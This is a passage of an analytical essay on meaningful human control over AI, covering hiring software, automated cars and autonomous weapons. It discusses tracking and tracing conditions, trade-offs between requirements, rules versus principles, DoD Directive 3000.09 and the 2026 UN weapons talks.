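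A defender of requirements can reply that everybody relies on evidence to judge understanding. Hospitals can't directly observe how well a surgeon understands her responsibilities, so they use examinations, supervised practice and references. The quality of the evidence is what matters, and an oral examination on the system's past failures would be better evidence than a certificate of attendance.

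The tracing condition is also easier to check than it first appears. A person can satisfy it by being *in a position to* understand, which depends partly on things outside their head, such as their access to test results, the time they have and what they were told about their role. An inspector can verify all of these. Writing a name on a form would not be enough. Kozlovski discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in 2018, and argues that a company does not achieve tracing by arbitrarily designating the safety driver as the responsible person. The driver would need suitable training and a realistic chance to act on the responsibility.

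### Control for what purpose?

People want human control over AI for at least five different purposes, and each would produce a different list for the hiring program:

- *Safety and accuracy.* A person should be involved wherever that reduces mistakes, which may be nowhere if the program does better alone.
- *Responsibility.* An identifiable person should answer for each rejection, even if her involvement does not make the decisions more accurate.
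- *Dignity.* Human beings should make serious decisions about other human beings.
- *Democratic consent.* Candidates should understand the process well enough to accept it or challenge it.
- *Stability of institutions.* The public should see that people are in charge, for which the mere appearance of control might be enough.

An employer could satisfy a list written for safety by showing that the program makes few mistakes, and leave rejected candidates with no means of challenging it. The wording of "meaningful human control" makes this kind of mismatch easy. The human could be the designer, the operator, the person whom the system judges or a government. The control could be over the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the decision to use AI for the task at all. On weapons, the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* reports that some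 treat the phrase as a moral imperative, others as an operational test and others as a means of complying with international law. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

This is probably the easiest omission to repair, because whoever writes a list can state its purpose at the top and check each item against it. But it is doubtful that human control would achieve some purposes, even without a list. Eggert (2024) argues this in *Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'*, a chapter on autonomous weapons. She uses "control" to mean direct, real-time control over life-and-death decisions, which is narrower than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea. She examines three problems that people expect such control to solve.

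One worry about autonomous weapons is that they will not comply with the laws of war. A human controller might prevent that, but the law permits some killing that is morally wrong. For example, it can permit an attack that kills civilians as a side effect even when the attacker is fighting for an unjust cause. A checklist drawn from the law would permit the same wrongful killing, even if the controller followed it carefully.

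One concern about dignity is that having an algorithm decide whether people die degrades them, because only a human being can grasp what it means to end a life. Eggert takes this concern seriously but replies that soldiers violate human dignity all the time. A sadist may fully understand the value of a life and still enjoy taking it. Perhaps the capacity for guilt and regret matters instead, but a record that a human approved the strike doesn't show that the person had that capacity.

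*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes that using an autonomous weapon respects dignity, at a basic level, if and only if the weapon acts as a responsible combatant would, including by minimizing incidental harm to non-combatants. On this view, dignity depends on how the victims are treated rather than on the killer's state of mind, so people can write it into requirements. But if dignity requires somebody to appreciate the gravity of the killing, this standard leaves out what critics care about.

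On responsibility, Eggert separates the wish to punish someone from the wish to compensate the victims. Only punishment needs a culpable person, since states sometimes pay reparations for wrongs whose perpetrators are long dead. She thinks control contributes to responsibility mainly by turning a weapon's wrongful harm into a human failure to prevent it. That requires specifying when the controller ought to have intervened. A checklist item that confirms there is a stop button does not include a duty to use it.

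If Eggert is right that meaningful human control never guaranteed respect for dignity, then turning control into a checklist does not remove that guarantee. She does not want to abandon meaningful human control, however.

### Whether there is room left to judge

Schwarz's objection goes further. She argues that the technology itself leaves the people in charge less and less room to act as moral agents. She rejects the view that a weapon is a neutral tool. On her account, the operator is one element in a system of sensors, software and screens, and the system shapes what the operator notices and which options seem available.

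Schwarz discusses ATLAS, a targeting system for ground vehicles that the US Army was developing around 2019. It was meant to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. The software would list "objects of interest" for a soldier to choose from. The Army stressed that the machine could not pull the trigger. Schwarz is concerned with everything that happens before that point, because the software has by then determined what the soldier considers and how quickly.

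Part of her argument is psychological. People can reason slowly and deliberately or quickly and automatically, and with computers they often do the latter, ignoring doubts and gaps in the evidence. Studies have consistently found that people trust a computer's recommendations uncritically, particularly when time is short, even if their job is to review them. She also argues that people often cannot follow how a system reached its result because it finds patterns that they cannot, which is the reason armed forces want such systems.

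Following Fischer and Ravizza, Schwarz holds that moral agents must reach decisions in a way that is their own and must know enough to foresee the likely outcomes. An operator who picks from a machine's list at the machine's pace may meet neither condition. Adding a checklist item, such as a course on the risks of trusting computers too much, would leave the operator in the same position.

A checklist cannot fix this, but it can rightly lead assessors to reject the system. The property of ability and authority already covers the operator's time as well as her skill. If an operator needs a minute to judge a target and the system allows five seconds, an honest assessor has to mark that property as unmet. So when speed and volume cause the problem, Schwarz's argument supports strict requirements.

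She also suggests that technology shapes people's moral ideas as well as their reaction times, which is harder to answer. An operator with plenty of time to decide might still treat the options on the screen as the only ones. But this would undermine checklists and unwritten professional judgement equally, so it is no reason to prefer either.

Schwarz also points out that people sometimes show mercy or make a sacrifice that no procedure required. Eggert gives the related example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer. In September 1983 he judged that a computer warning of an American missile launch was a false alarm, and went against protocol by not acting on it. Nobody could have written his judgement into a list beforehand. But a requirement can keep a post for someone like Petrov, with enough time and information to doubt the machine and permission to depart from the procedure.

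### The case for writing it down

Defenders of requirements can accept much of this criticism and still hold that an unspecified ideal is worse, because it constrains no one. The British promise of human control over weapons secured none of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven care about, and it left room for the self-firing aircraft in the ministry's own doctrine note. Even a crude requirement that a person authorise each attack would have ruled that aircraft out, though it would have missed most of their other concerns.

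Writing a requirement down also exposes the value choices in it. A candidate rejected for not being "a good fit" has nothing definite to object to, but could object if the employer had to write that competence means resembling current staff who got good reviews. Baum and colleagues make a similar point about their agenda, which commits the person who writes it as well as the agent. The professor in their example might privately hold a stricter standard of confidentiality than her university requires. The agent has to follow one of the two, and she may not notice that she has a choice until she tries to write the standard down or sees what the agent did. Because reasonable people would write different agendas, Baum and colleagues want each one to identify its provisional parts and be open to challenge.

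Making a requirement more specific can also add moral content, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues did when they turned tracing into explicit links. In Herbert's case, one engineer at the software company who knew about the bias and knew she would be blamed for it could be enough to satisfy tracing. Explicit links would also require Herbert to be aware of his own responsibility when he rejects April, and a path from the decision to reject her back to the choices that produced it.

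Baum and colleagues add what they call strict moral answerability. If an agent causes a kind of harm that its user's role required her to guard against, she owes the victims an explanation, even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen the harm. This is controversial. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so someone with faultless judgement has nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues reply that the user had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, which entitles others to demand an answer from her but not to blame her.

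Baum and colleagues acknowledge two limits to this defence. Agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control when people produce them as a ritual, and the people affected by a written choice can challenge it only if they have the standing and resources to do so. A student whose meetings the agent keeps declining would need to know that the agenda exists, have a recognised right to an answer, and find the time to press for one.

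## What happens when the requirements conflict?

A team may find that it cannot meet all its requirements. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect improving any of the four properties to increase meaningful human control. That holds if the other three stay the same, but a change that improves one property often worsens another. They recognise that different people's moral reasons can conflict, and they want designers to account for this when specifying the domain, but they give no procedure for trading one property against another.

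### Four conflicts

The moral operational design domain needs firm limits, but a person with the authority to control the system must be able to overrule it. Suppose a car's software prevents it from leaving the road. The driver then cannot mount the kerb to let an ambulance past, Suryana's example of an illegal act that people often see as serving the common good. But if the driver can switch the limit off, a passenger who wants to drive over a neighbour's flower bed can switch it off too.

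Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend envelope protection, which blocks a pilot's commands as well as the software's, but they also want people to decide when a system should leave its domain. These recommendations conflict when a person wants to go beyond the limits. One compromise is to apply the limits only to the AI, so that a person who takes over can exceed them. Another is to give a supervisor elsewhere the power to override them. That supervisor would not share an operator's grudge against a neighbour, but may not see an approaching ambulance in time.

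Fixed boundaries can also conflict with compatible representations, because a written boundary stays the same until somebody rewrites it, while representations have to change along with people's reasons. Suppose a company approves its hiring program for sales jobs on the understanding that a competent salesperson is persuasive. A year later the sales managers care more about honesty, and the developers retrain the program to match. But the people who approved its use for sales jobs were assessing the earlier version. If the company instead freezes the program until the next review, the approval stays valid, but the program keeps selecting for persuasiveness, which is no longer the managers' top priority.

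Local driving customs raise the same problem for cars. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles. One wanted cars to adapt to regional habits of giving way. Another said that cars should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers routinely ignore it, but should exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic when keeping to the limit would be more dangerous. A designer trying to write down which boundaries may move would have trouble getting a simple rule even from this one expert.

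Explanations help people to understand a system and be aware of their responsibility, but they take time to read. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) says that meaningful human control over a military robot requires enough time for the operator to understand the incoming information and decide. Suppose a clerk reviews 60 recommendations an hour, or one a minute. An explanation that takes 10 seconds to read leaves 50 seconds for judgement, and a fuller one that takes 45 seconds leaves 15. Halving the workload would leave 75 seconds even with the fuller explanation, but the organisation would lose much of the speed it bought the system for. *Meaningful Human Command* calls it seemingly paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them to meet control requirements. That seems too strong, since people routinely accept limits on fast machines, such as speed limiters on lorries.

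Designers can avoid part of this conflict by separating what a person needs before acting from what can wait. In an example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a car pulls over at an accident before it reminds the driver of the duty to help. Similarly, saving a full explanation for later would help investigators trace a decision without using up the time available to make it, but it would not help the person who had to decide understand more at the time.

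The remaining conflict is between tracking and tracing. Tracking may require a system to respond to many people's reasons, while tracing requires a link to someone who can answer for the result. On a road, the relevant reasons may come from the driver, the cyclist ahead and the policymaker who set the traffic rules. If a car weighs all their reasons and pulls out to overtake, none of those people decided that it should. The engineer who set how much each reason counts probably comes closest to having made that decision, and she may never have considered that road. If the car followed only the driver, the link would be clearer, but the cyclist's reasons would no longer count.

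*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who work with swarms of robots, allows the responsible party in the tracing condition to be a "human or institution". This eases the conflict, because an institution can take in many people's reasons and still answer for the outcome. But it also weakens the condition. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's weapon example, the programmers met one half of the condition and the commanders met the other. If both groups belonged to the same army, an assessor could pass the weapon on the grounds that the army met both halves. It seems better to let many people's reasons affect the system and make one person answerable for how it combines them.

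### Ability, authority and responsibility

Making one person answerable is fair only if she could have changed the outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues express this with an ordering that they borrow from Frank Flemisch and other researchers on human-machine systems:

$$\text{ability} \ge \text{authority} \ge \text{responsibility}$$

Responsibility, authority and ability have no common unit, so the ordering is easiest to read as a statement about tasks. Let $R$ be the set of tasks a person is responsible for, $U$ the set she has authority over, and $A$ the set she can perform. The ordering is then $R \subseteq U \subseteq A$, which means she is responsible only for tasks she has authority over, and has authority only over tasks she can perform.

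Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later reverse part of this in their practical considerations, where they write that "authority should not be smaller than ability". The published version has the same wording. This is probably a slip, because they have just explained that authority must not exceed ability. But a checklist item copied from that passage would accept a driver who may take the wheel at any moment but never gets enough warning to do so. That driver has more authority than ability, which is a failure under the original ordering.

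Ability also has several parts, and plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this principle to people who supervise AI agents that write and change software, and treats authority, access, tooling and time as separate requirements. An engineer may have permission to stop an agent but no way to see what it is doing, or may see the problem but have no tool to undo it. If the company holds her responsible anyway, responsibility "has followed proximity rather than control".

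The recommended fix is to give the engineer whatever is missing, subject to least privilege, the security principle that people get only the access their task needs. That brings back the conflict between limits and authority, since an engineer with access only for the expected faults may be unable to deal with an unexpected one. There may also be more to balance than these three concepts. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate meaningful human control to autonomy and accountability as well in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*.

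### A warning that comes too late

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) warns its driver 3 seconds, or 90 metres, before it reaches a hazard. The driver needs 6 seconds to look up, understand the problem and complete a response. He has the authority to brake or steer, and the manual makes him responsible for doing so, but he is not able to do it in time. (The figures are hypothetical, and for simplicity he needs 6 seconds at any speed.) The designer could make one of four changes:

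- *Earlier warning.* The car travels 180 metres in 6 seconds, so its sensors would have to recognise the hazard at twice the distance.
- *Lower speed.* If the sensors still reach only 90 metres, the car can go no faster than $90/6 = 15$ metres per second (54 km/h). A 20-kilometre journey would take about 22 minutes instead of 11.
- *Automatic braking.* To stop within 90 metres, the car must slow by $30^2/(2 \times 90) = 5$ metres per second every second. That is possible on a dry road, but it leaves no margin. On a slippery road where the car can manage only 3, it would reach the hazard at about 19 metres per second (68 km/h).
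- *Less responsibility.* The manufacturer could rewrite the manual so that the driver does not answer for hazards announced less than 6 seconds ahead.

The changes affect the four properties in different ways:

| Change | Moral operational design domain | Compatible representations | Ability and authority | Explicit links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | Shrinks to roads and weather in which the sensors reach 180 metres | The car reports hazards it is less sure of, and false alarms may teach the driver to ignore it | The driver has enough time and keeps his authority | The driver can fairly answer for his response, and designers for the rate of false alarms |
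| Lower speed | Excludes roads where a slow car is a danger to others | The driver needs to know why the car is slow | The driver has enough time but loses the authority to go faster | Must also lead to whoever set the speed |
| Automatic braking | Excludes roads too slippery for the car to stop | The driver must know when the car will brake, and the car must detect whether he is already steering | The stop no longer depends on the driver's ability, and he loses authority if he cannot cancel it | Must lead to the people who designed and approved the braking |
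| Less responsibility | Stays the same, although the car cannot handle this hazard | The driver must know what he no longer answers for | The driver still has 3 seconds, and more authority than ability | Must lead to someone else, or there is a responsibility gap |

Rewriting the manual is the cheapest change but also the worst, because it removes the unfairness to the driver without stopping the car from hitting the hazard. The manufacturer could even satisfy the ordering completely by removing the steering wheel and the brake pedal as well. The driver would then have no responsibility or authority, so any level of ability would be enough. The ordering therefore protects people from unfair blame, but it does not ensure that anyone is in control. An assessor also has to check that somebody else has the ability, authority and responsibility that the driver lacks.

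Any of the other three changes, or a mixture of them, could be reasonable. For example, a warning at 120 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second would also give the driver his 6 seconds. The ordering rules out the original design but does not determine which of these designs to choose.

### Ways of settling a conflict

A team could rank its requirements and follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's sketch works this way, since their car follows a proximal reason only if no more distal reason conflicts with it. A case that Suryana and colleagues put to 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, shows how hard it is to set such a ranking. The experts watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines, which vehicles may not cross. The passenger has an important meeting. The cyclist is travelling at half the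 car's speed, the opposite lane is empty, and no safe passing zone is in sight. The researchers asked the experts what would happen next and why.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's ranking would keep the car behind the cyclist, because traffic law is more distal than the passenger's plan to arrive on time. Only one expert, a specialist in the law of automated vehicles, said outright that the car should stay behind. Several said it should overtake even if this meant crossing the lines. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the experts treated safety as non-negotiable and obedience to the law as conditional, often putting safety or traffic flow first.

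That amounts to ranking safety first, but the ranking would not determine whether the car should overtake. Some experts cited safety as a reason to stay behind, because overtaking is risky, while others cited it as a reason to overtake, because a slow car disrupts traffic. One also remarked that a car that put zero risk first might not move at all, so "safety first" cannot mean that every gain in safety outweighs everything else. Suryana and colleagues think that fixed hierarchies would be hard to implement. They propose that cars put safety first and depart from the law when strict obedience would undermine key values and the departure is justified, but someone still has to judge when those conditions are met.

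The evidence for the experts' ranking is fairly thin. The researchers mainly asked for predictions, so the opinions about what the car should do came from experts who volunteered them. The researchers inferred the order of priority from how the experts combined their reasons. The interviews also included a ranking exercise, but the researchers left it for later work. The experts were also speaking on behalf of cyclists, drivers and policymakers, who might rank the reasons differently.

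Minimum thresholds avoid the need to say which requirement matters most. They suit requirements with a physical basis, such as the driver's 6 seconds, but for most moral reasons someone has to choose a number. In one simulation, Suryana gave each person's reason a score between 0 and 1 and set a threshold of 0.7. The car followed a cyclist for 11.5 seconds, until the driver's score for saving time fell below the threshold. It then planned a new path, overtook, and reached its goal after 18 seconds. Other scores fell temporarily while it was overtaking because it came close to the cyclist and broke the lane rule. Suryana acknowledges that the threshold signals a conflict but does not resolve it. There may also be no path that meets every threshold, or several that do.

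Weighted scoring always gives a result, though sometimes it is a tie. Suryana tried it in a second simulation, in which the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. A policymaker cares about lane discipline, the driver about time, and the cyclist about safety and comfort. Formulas rate each path from 0 to 1 for each of these people at every moment, and the program averages the ratings over the journey. If $S_i(T)$ is person $i$'s average for path $T$ and $w_i$ is the weight given to that person, the path's final score is

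$$S(T) = B(w)\sum_i w_i S_i(T).$$

With equal weights, the overtake with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. This is odd for a method that gives the cyclist a third of the weight. Averaging over time may be part of the reason, because a brief danger barely lowers the average. If the cyclist's rating dropped to 0 for one second of a 20-second manoeuvre and was 1 for the rest, the average would still be 0.95. The highest-scoring option also depended heavily on the weights. Favouring the cyclist led to the overtake with the large gap, favouring the policymaker led to staying behind, and in some cases a small shift in the weights changed the result.

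The factor $B(w)$ is a balance function, meant to discourage designers from neglecting anyone:

$$B(w) = \left(1 - \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (w_i - w_i^*)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i^*)^2}}\right)\min_i \frac{w_i}{w_i^*}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $w_i^*$ is each person's ideal weight, normally $1/n$. The function equals 1 when the weights are ideal and 0 when someone has no weight at all. (For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 the dissertation gives 0.487, but the printed formula gives about 0.404.)

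The balance function depends only on the weights, so once a designer has fixed them, it multiplies every path's score by the same number and cannot change which path scores highest. If someone's weight is zero, every path scores zero and the car has no basis for choosing. Replacing the balance function with another positive function of the weights alone would not change the ranking either, although Suryana suggests that a designer who wants stricter obedience to the law may sometimes need to change the function as well as the weights. A better way to protect the cyclist would be a threshold that rejects any path on which the cyclist's rating falls too low at any moment.

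The method helps with tracing because it records the trade-off. An inspector can see the weights, or work backwards from a decision to the weights that could have produced it, and then ask who chose them. But the evidence comes from a simulation with one car and one cyclist, and Suryana leaves open how to choose the weights.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting limits what any formula for resolving these conflicts can achieve. With three or more options, no rule can always combine several rankings into one while meeting a few modest conditions, including that no single ranking always prevails. A strict priority order breaks that condition. The theorem doesn't apply to weighted scoring, which uses scores instead of rankings, but weighted scoring depends on the assumption that a tenth of a point of the cyclist's comfort is comparable with a tenth of a point of the driver's time.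 Kozlovski's doubt about a common unit for reasons applies to that assumption.

People can instead deliberate about each case. A hiring panel can do this in an afternoon, but a driver with 3 seconds cannot. Suryana and colleagues point out that human drivers make such choices case by case, whereas an automated system has to encode the trade-off across all vehicles. For fast systems, people therefore have to deliberate before deployment and again after incidents, and they will produce a ranking, a threshold or a set of weights. A sensible team would probably combine the methods, using thresholds to discard unacceptable designs and deliberation to choose among the rest. It could also use scores to check how much its choice depends on uncertain weights.

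### Can a list contain its own tie-breaking rule?

A checklist can include tie-breaking rules, and for some conflicts it should, but each rule will leave some cases to judgement. An item could require the car to brake whenever the driver has less than 6 seconds to respond. That rule works because people have already decided how much time is enough. An item that puts safety first would not settle the cyclist case, because the experts disagreed about which action was safer. The team could define the safer action as the one with fewer expected injuries, but someone would still have to estimate the injuries and decide whether a tiny reduction justifies a long wait behind a bicycle.

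The team could end this process with a default, such as "if still in doubt, stay behind the cyclist". The list would then always produce an answer, but it would give the same answer even if an ambulance were waiting behind the car. Someone has to notice that the case is unusual and have the authority to depart from the default.

A list can at least require the team to record its judgement, including which requirements conflicted, which one the team weakened and why, and who has the authority to reopen the decision. An inspector could check that the record exists and question the person named in it, though this would not show that the decision was right. For the car with the late warning, the team might record that the company chose automatic braking over a lower speed, that the car may not stop in time on a slippery road, and who accepted that risk.

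## Should the requirements be written as rules or as principles?

A rule specifies in advance exactly what to do, such as a requirement that a car warn its driver at least 6 seconds before a hazard. A principle states an aim and leaves its application to judgement. If the requirement is only that the driver have enough time to respond, somebody must decide later how much time is enough for each road and each driver. (Lawyers often call such a principle a "standard", but here "technical standard" means only an engineering document.) The US military, the UN weapons negotiators and the EU have all written requirements for human control that mix rules and principles.

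### Deciding in advance or afterwards

American judges disagreed about this choice in the 1920s and 1930s, in cases about drivers at railway crossings. Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the driver's duty was clear enough for a simple rule requiring drivers to stop and look. Benjamin Cardozo replied with situations in which stopping to look would be unwise. According to Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), Holmes might have answered that these were exceptions, and that a rule is more predictable than a jury's view of due care.

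Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treated the choice as an economic one. In Kaplow's account, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a principle requires afterwards. Working out a good rule is expensive, but lawmakers do it once. Under a principle, everyone has to work out what it probably requires in their own case, and so does whoever enforces it.

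A simplified version of the argument shows when a rule pays. Suppose a rule costs $F$ more to write than a principle, and that working out what the law requires costs $c_p$ per case under the principle and $c_r$ under the rule. If the situation comes up $n$ times, the rule is cheaper when

$$n(c_p - c_r) > F.$$

If a hypothetical study of drivers' reaction times cost €1 million and saved €1,000 on each later assessment of a car, the resulting rule would pay for itself after 1,000 assessments. For human control, this favours rules where the same situation keeps recurring, as with warning times in cars, and principles where hardly anyone would reuse the answer, as with a new weapon in unusual terrain. The calculation leaves out the harm from a wrong decision, which can justify a rule even for a very rare event if the harm would be catastrophic.

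People often complain that rules cover too much or too little. A rule requiring 6 seconds' warning would reject a car that gives alert professional drivers 5 seconds, and accept one that gives a frail driver 6 seconds when he needs 8. Kaplow attributes this problem to how detailed the law is, rather than to whether it is a rule or a principle. A rule could set different times for different drivers, and an inspector could apply a principle crudely by checking only whether there was a warning. So when a checklist is crude, the cause may be too little detail rather than the decision to fix its items in advance. But adding detail takes a lot of work, and someone has to foresee which distinctions will matter.

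In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the criminologist John Braithwaite argues that rules give certainty only when the conduct they govern is simple and stable. Where conduct is complex, changes often and involves large economic interests, he thinks principles can be more certain. A long list of precise rules has gaps, and people with money at stake will look for them, so it becomes hard to know which rule will govern the next case. Braithwaite adds that principles work best when regulators and the people they regulate talk often enough to develop a shared understanding of what the principles mean.

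*The Politics of Legalism* (1995), by John and Valerie Braithwaite, compared Australian nursing-home inspectors, who used 31 broad standards, with American ones, who had hundreds of detailed requirements. The Australian ratings were more consistent. Nobody can properly check hundreds of items on one visit, so different American inspectors concentrated on different ones. The two countries' inspectors also worked in different ways, so the number of items may not explain the whole difference, but the result is a reason to doubt that a longer checklist is more reliable.

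Both theories support a rule for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since the task is narrow and much the same each time. They seem to conflict over a hiring program that screens thousands of candidates and is retrained by its developer every few months. Kaplow's argument supports a rule because there are so many candidates, whereas Braithwaite's suggests that a precise rule would soon be out of date. The cost formula can account for this if $n$ counts only the cases that arise before the rule needs rewriting. A rule about the program's current version might then apply to too few cases to justify writing it, while a rule that recruiters must be able to see the whole application could last for years.

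### If-then rules for weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), a legal scholar and a philosopher of science, make the most detailed proposal for rules in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. They reject any single formula for all weapons. Control only at the planning stage, which the Dutch government had considered sufficient, would leave a weapon unrestrained after launch, even if civilians then arrived. A ban on all autonomy would prohibit missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which few people object to. A requirement that every weapon have a human supervisor would give the supervisor only an illusion of control if the weapon was fast enough.

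They instead distinguish five levels, from the most human control to the least:

1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

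"Bridge rules" are if-then rules that set the level of human control required for each use of a weapon. The "if" part describes the weapon's purpose, where it will operate and how it works, including whether it attacks people or objects, whether civilians may be present, and whether it can learn or loiter in search of a target. The rules are meant to ensure that people can stop a malfunctioning weapon, can be held criminally responsible for what it does, and make life-and-death decisions themselves.

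By default, a weapon needs level 1 or 2. States can agree by consensus on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest level 3 for targets that people chose at the planning stage, since an operator then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They also suggest it for attacks on people in fully structured places without civilians, because the operator can still check whether someone is wounded or surrendering. Level 5 is normally unacceptable.

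Under one of their rules, level 4 is enough if a weapon is purely defensive, fires only at objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting. A ship's anti-missile gun on the open sea meets these conditions. An operator must supervise the gun and be able to override it, but need not select each incoming missile, which would probably take too long. An inspector could check most of this from the gun's software, its controls and the ship's position. But if the ship enters a busy strait under an airline route, someone has to judge whether the setting is still "sufficiently structured", because the rule includes no numerical threshold.

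The scheme is harder to apply to Brimstone, a British missile. In one mode, the operator marks out an area, known as a kill box, and the missile searches it for a target. The missile can't loiter, so the operator has to be convinced that the area contains valid targets or risk wasting the shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case, but they conclude that the missile makes the targeting decision and that states should not make an exception for it. Yet they count a salvo fired at a specific line of enemy tanks as level 1, even though the missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank.

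Suppose an operator sees four tanks alone in a desert and draws the kill box tightly around them. Her decision hardly differs from the decision to fire the salvo, because she knows what the missiles will hit. If she draws the box ten kilometres wide, a missile may hit a vehicle she never saw. Somewhere between these two sizes, the weapon goes straight from level 1 to level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow for this by accepting level 5 if the limits on space and time are so tight that the targeting decisions are reliably traceable to people. That condition is sensible, but it is a principle, and they do not say how tight the limits must be.

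Brimstone's history gives some support to their caution. An earlier version had only the autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser. This is good evidence about fighting among civilians, but weaker evidence about attacking tanks in an empty desert.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's default matters most for weapons that nobody foresaw. An earlier proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. A new weapon outside both bans would be lawful if it met the restrictions. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, a person would have to choose its targets until states agreed otherwise. This prevents a government from exploiting gaps in the rules, but any single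 state could block a reasonable exception.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

US policy on autonomous weapons begins with a principle. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

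The United States defends the open wording by arguing that no fixed level of human judgment suits every situation, and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person. It also objects to the word "control", which it says would "obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". The Lieber Institute's discussion gives an example of the difficulty. States that favour meaningful human control told the UN in 2024 that people should be able to interrupt or deactivate a weapon. But some munitions cannot be called back after launch, even though a person clearly decided to launch them. A rule requiring every weapon to have a working stop function would prohibit these munitions.

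This is a good objection to a uniform rule, but not to Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, which assigns different levels to different weapons. Changing "control" to "judgment" also weakens the requirement, because a commander can exercise judgment by thinking carefully before she launches a weapon, even if the weapon then fails to track her reasons. The directive partly makes up for this elsewhere. It says a weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator.

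The directive is much more precise about who must approve a weapon. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings can require a new review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that target objects to defend bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or overwhelming attacks. This is close to Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule for defensive weapons, but when a weapon doesn't qualify, their scheme would normally require a person to choose the targets, whereas the directive requires a review by officials, who may still approve the weapon.

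Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive's 2023 revision added a full-page flow chart of go/no-go decisions and turned a vague review into a clear procedure, but set no major new limits on autonomous weapons. So the Pentagon wrote rules for the procedure and left the outcome to a principle. Outsiders can't easily tell how officials apply that principle, so they have little basis for predicting the next decision. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review, which had existed since 2012. When campaigners asked about this in 2023, a defence official would not comment on individual weapons.

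### The UN talks

Governments have faced similar problems in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft by the convention's group of government experts, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft kept the word "control", but "context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate".

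A later draft, from July 2026, combined the principle with more specific provisions, which the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes. Paragraph 36 required human judgement and control and listed four measures for putting them into practice. The ICRC urged governments to keep these measures at their current level of detail. Another paragraph prohibited using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require.

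The ICRC also wanted two firmer rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus may become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one before the missile arrives, but a tank remains a military object. A rule works well here because the commander can check in advance whether a target is military by nature, and that is unlikely to change.

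The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It contains elements for a possible agreement, "without prejudging its nature". In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair says the elements require control and human judgement and specify how people are to exercise them. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that the final text had lost important paragraphs. The July draft is therefore not a reliable guide to the adopted wording.

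Governments also read the adopted principle differently. Turkey stated on the last day of the experts' talks, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia said at the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini had observed that the ambiguity of "meaningful human control" helps governments with different positions to negotiate. It also lets them agree on wording without agreeing on what it requires. Braithwaite's case for principles depends on a shared understanding, which is largely missing here.

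On 21 November 2026 the convention's member states agreed to further talks to develop rules within two years, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report that The News International carried. The legal force of the text matters as much as its wording, because a vague principle that a court can enforce may achieve more than a precise rule that isn't binding.

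### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

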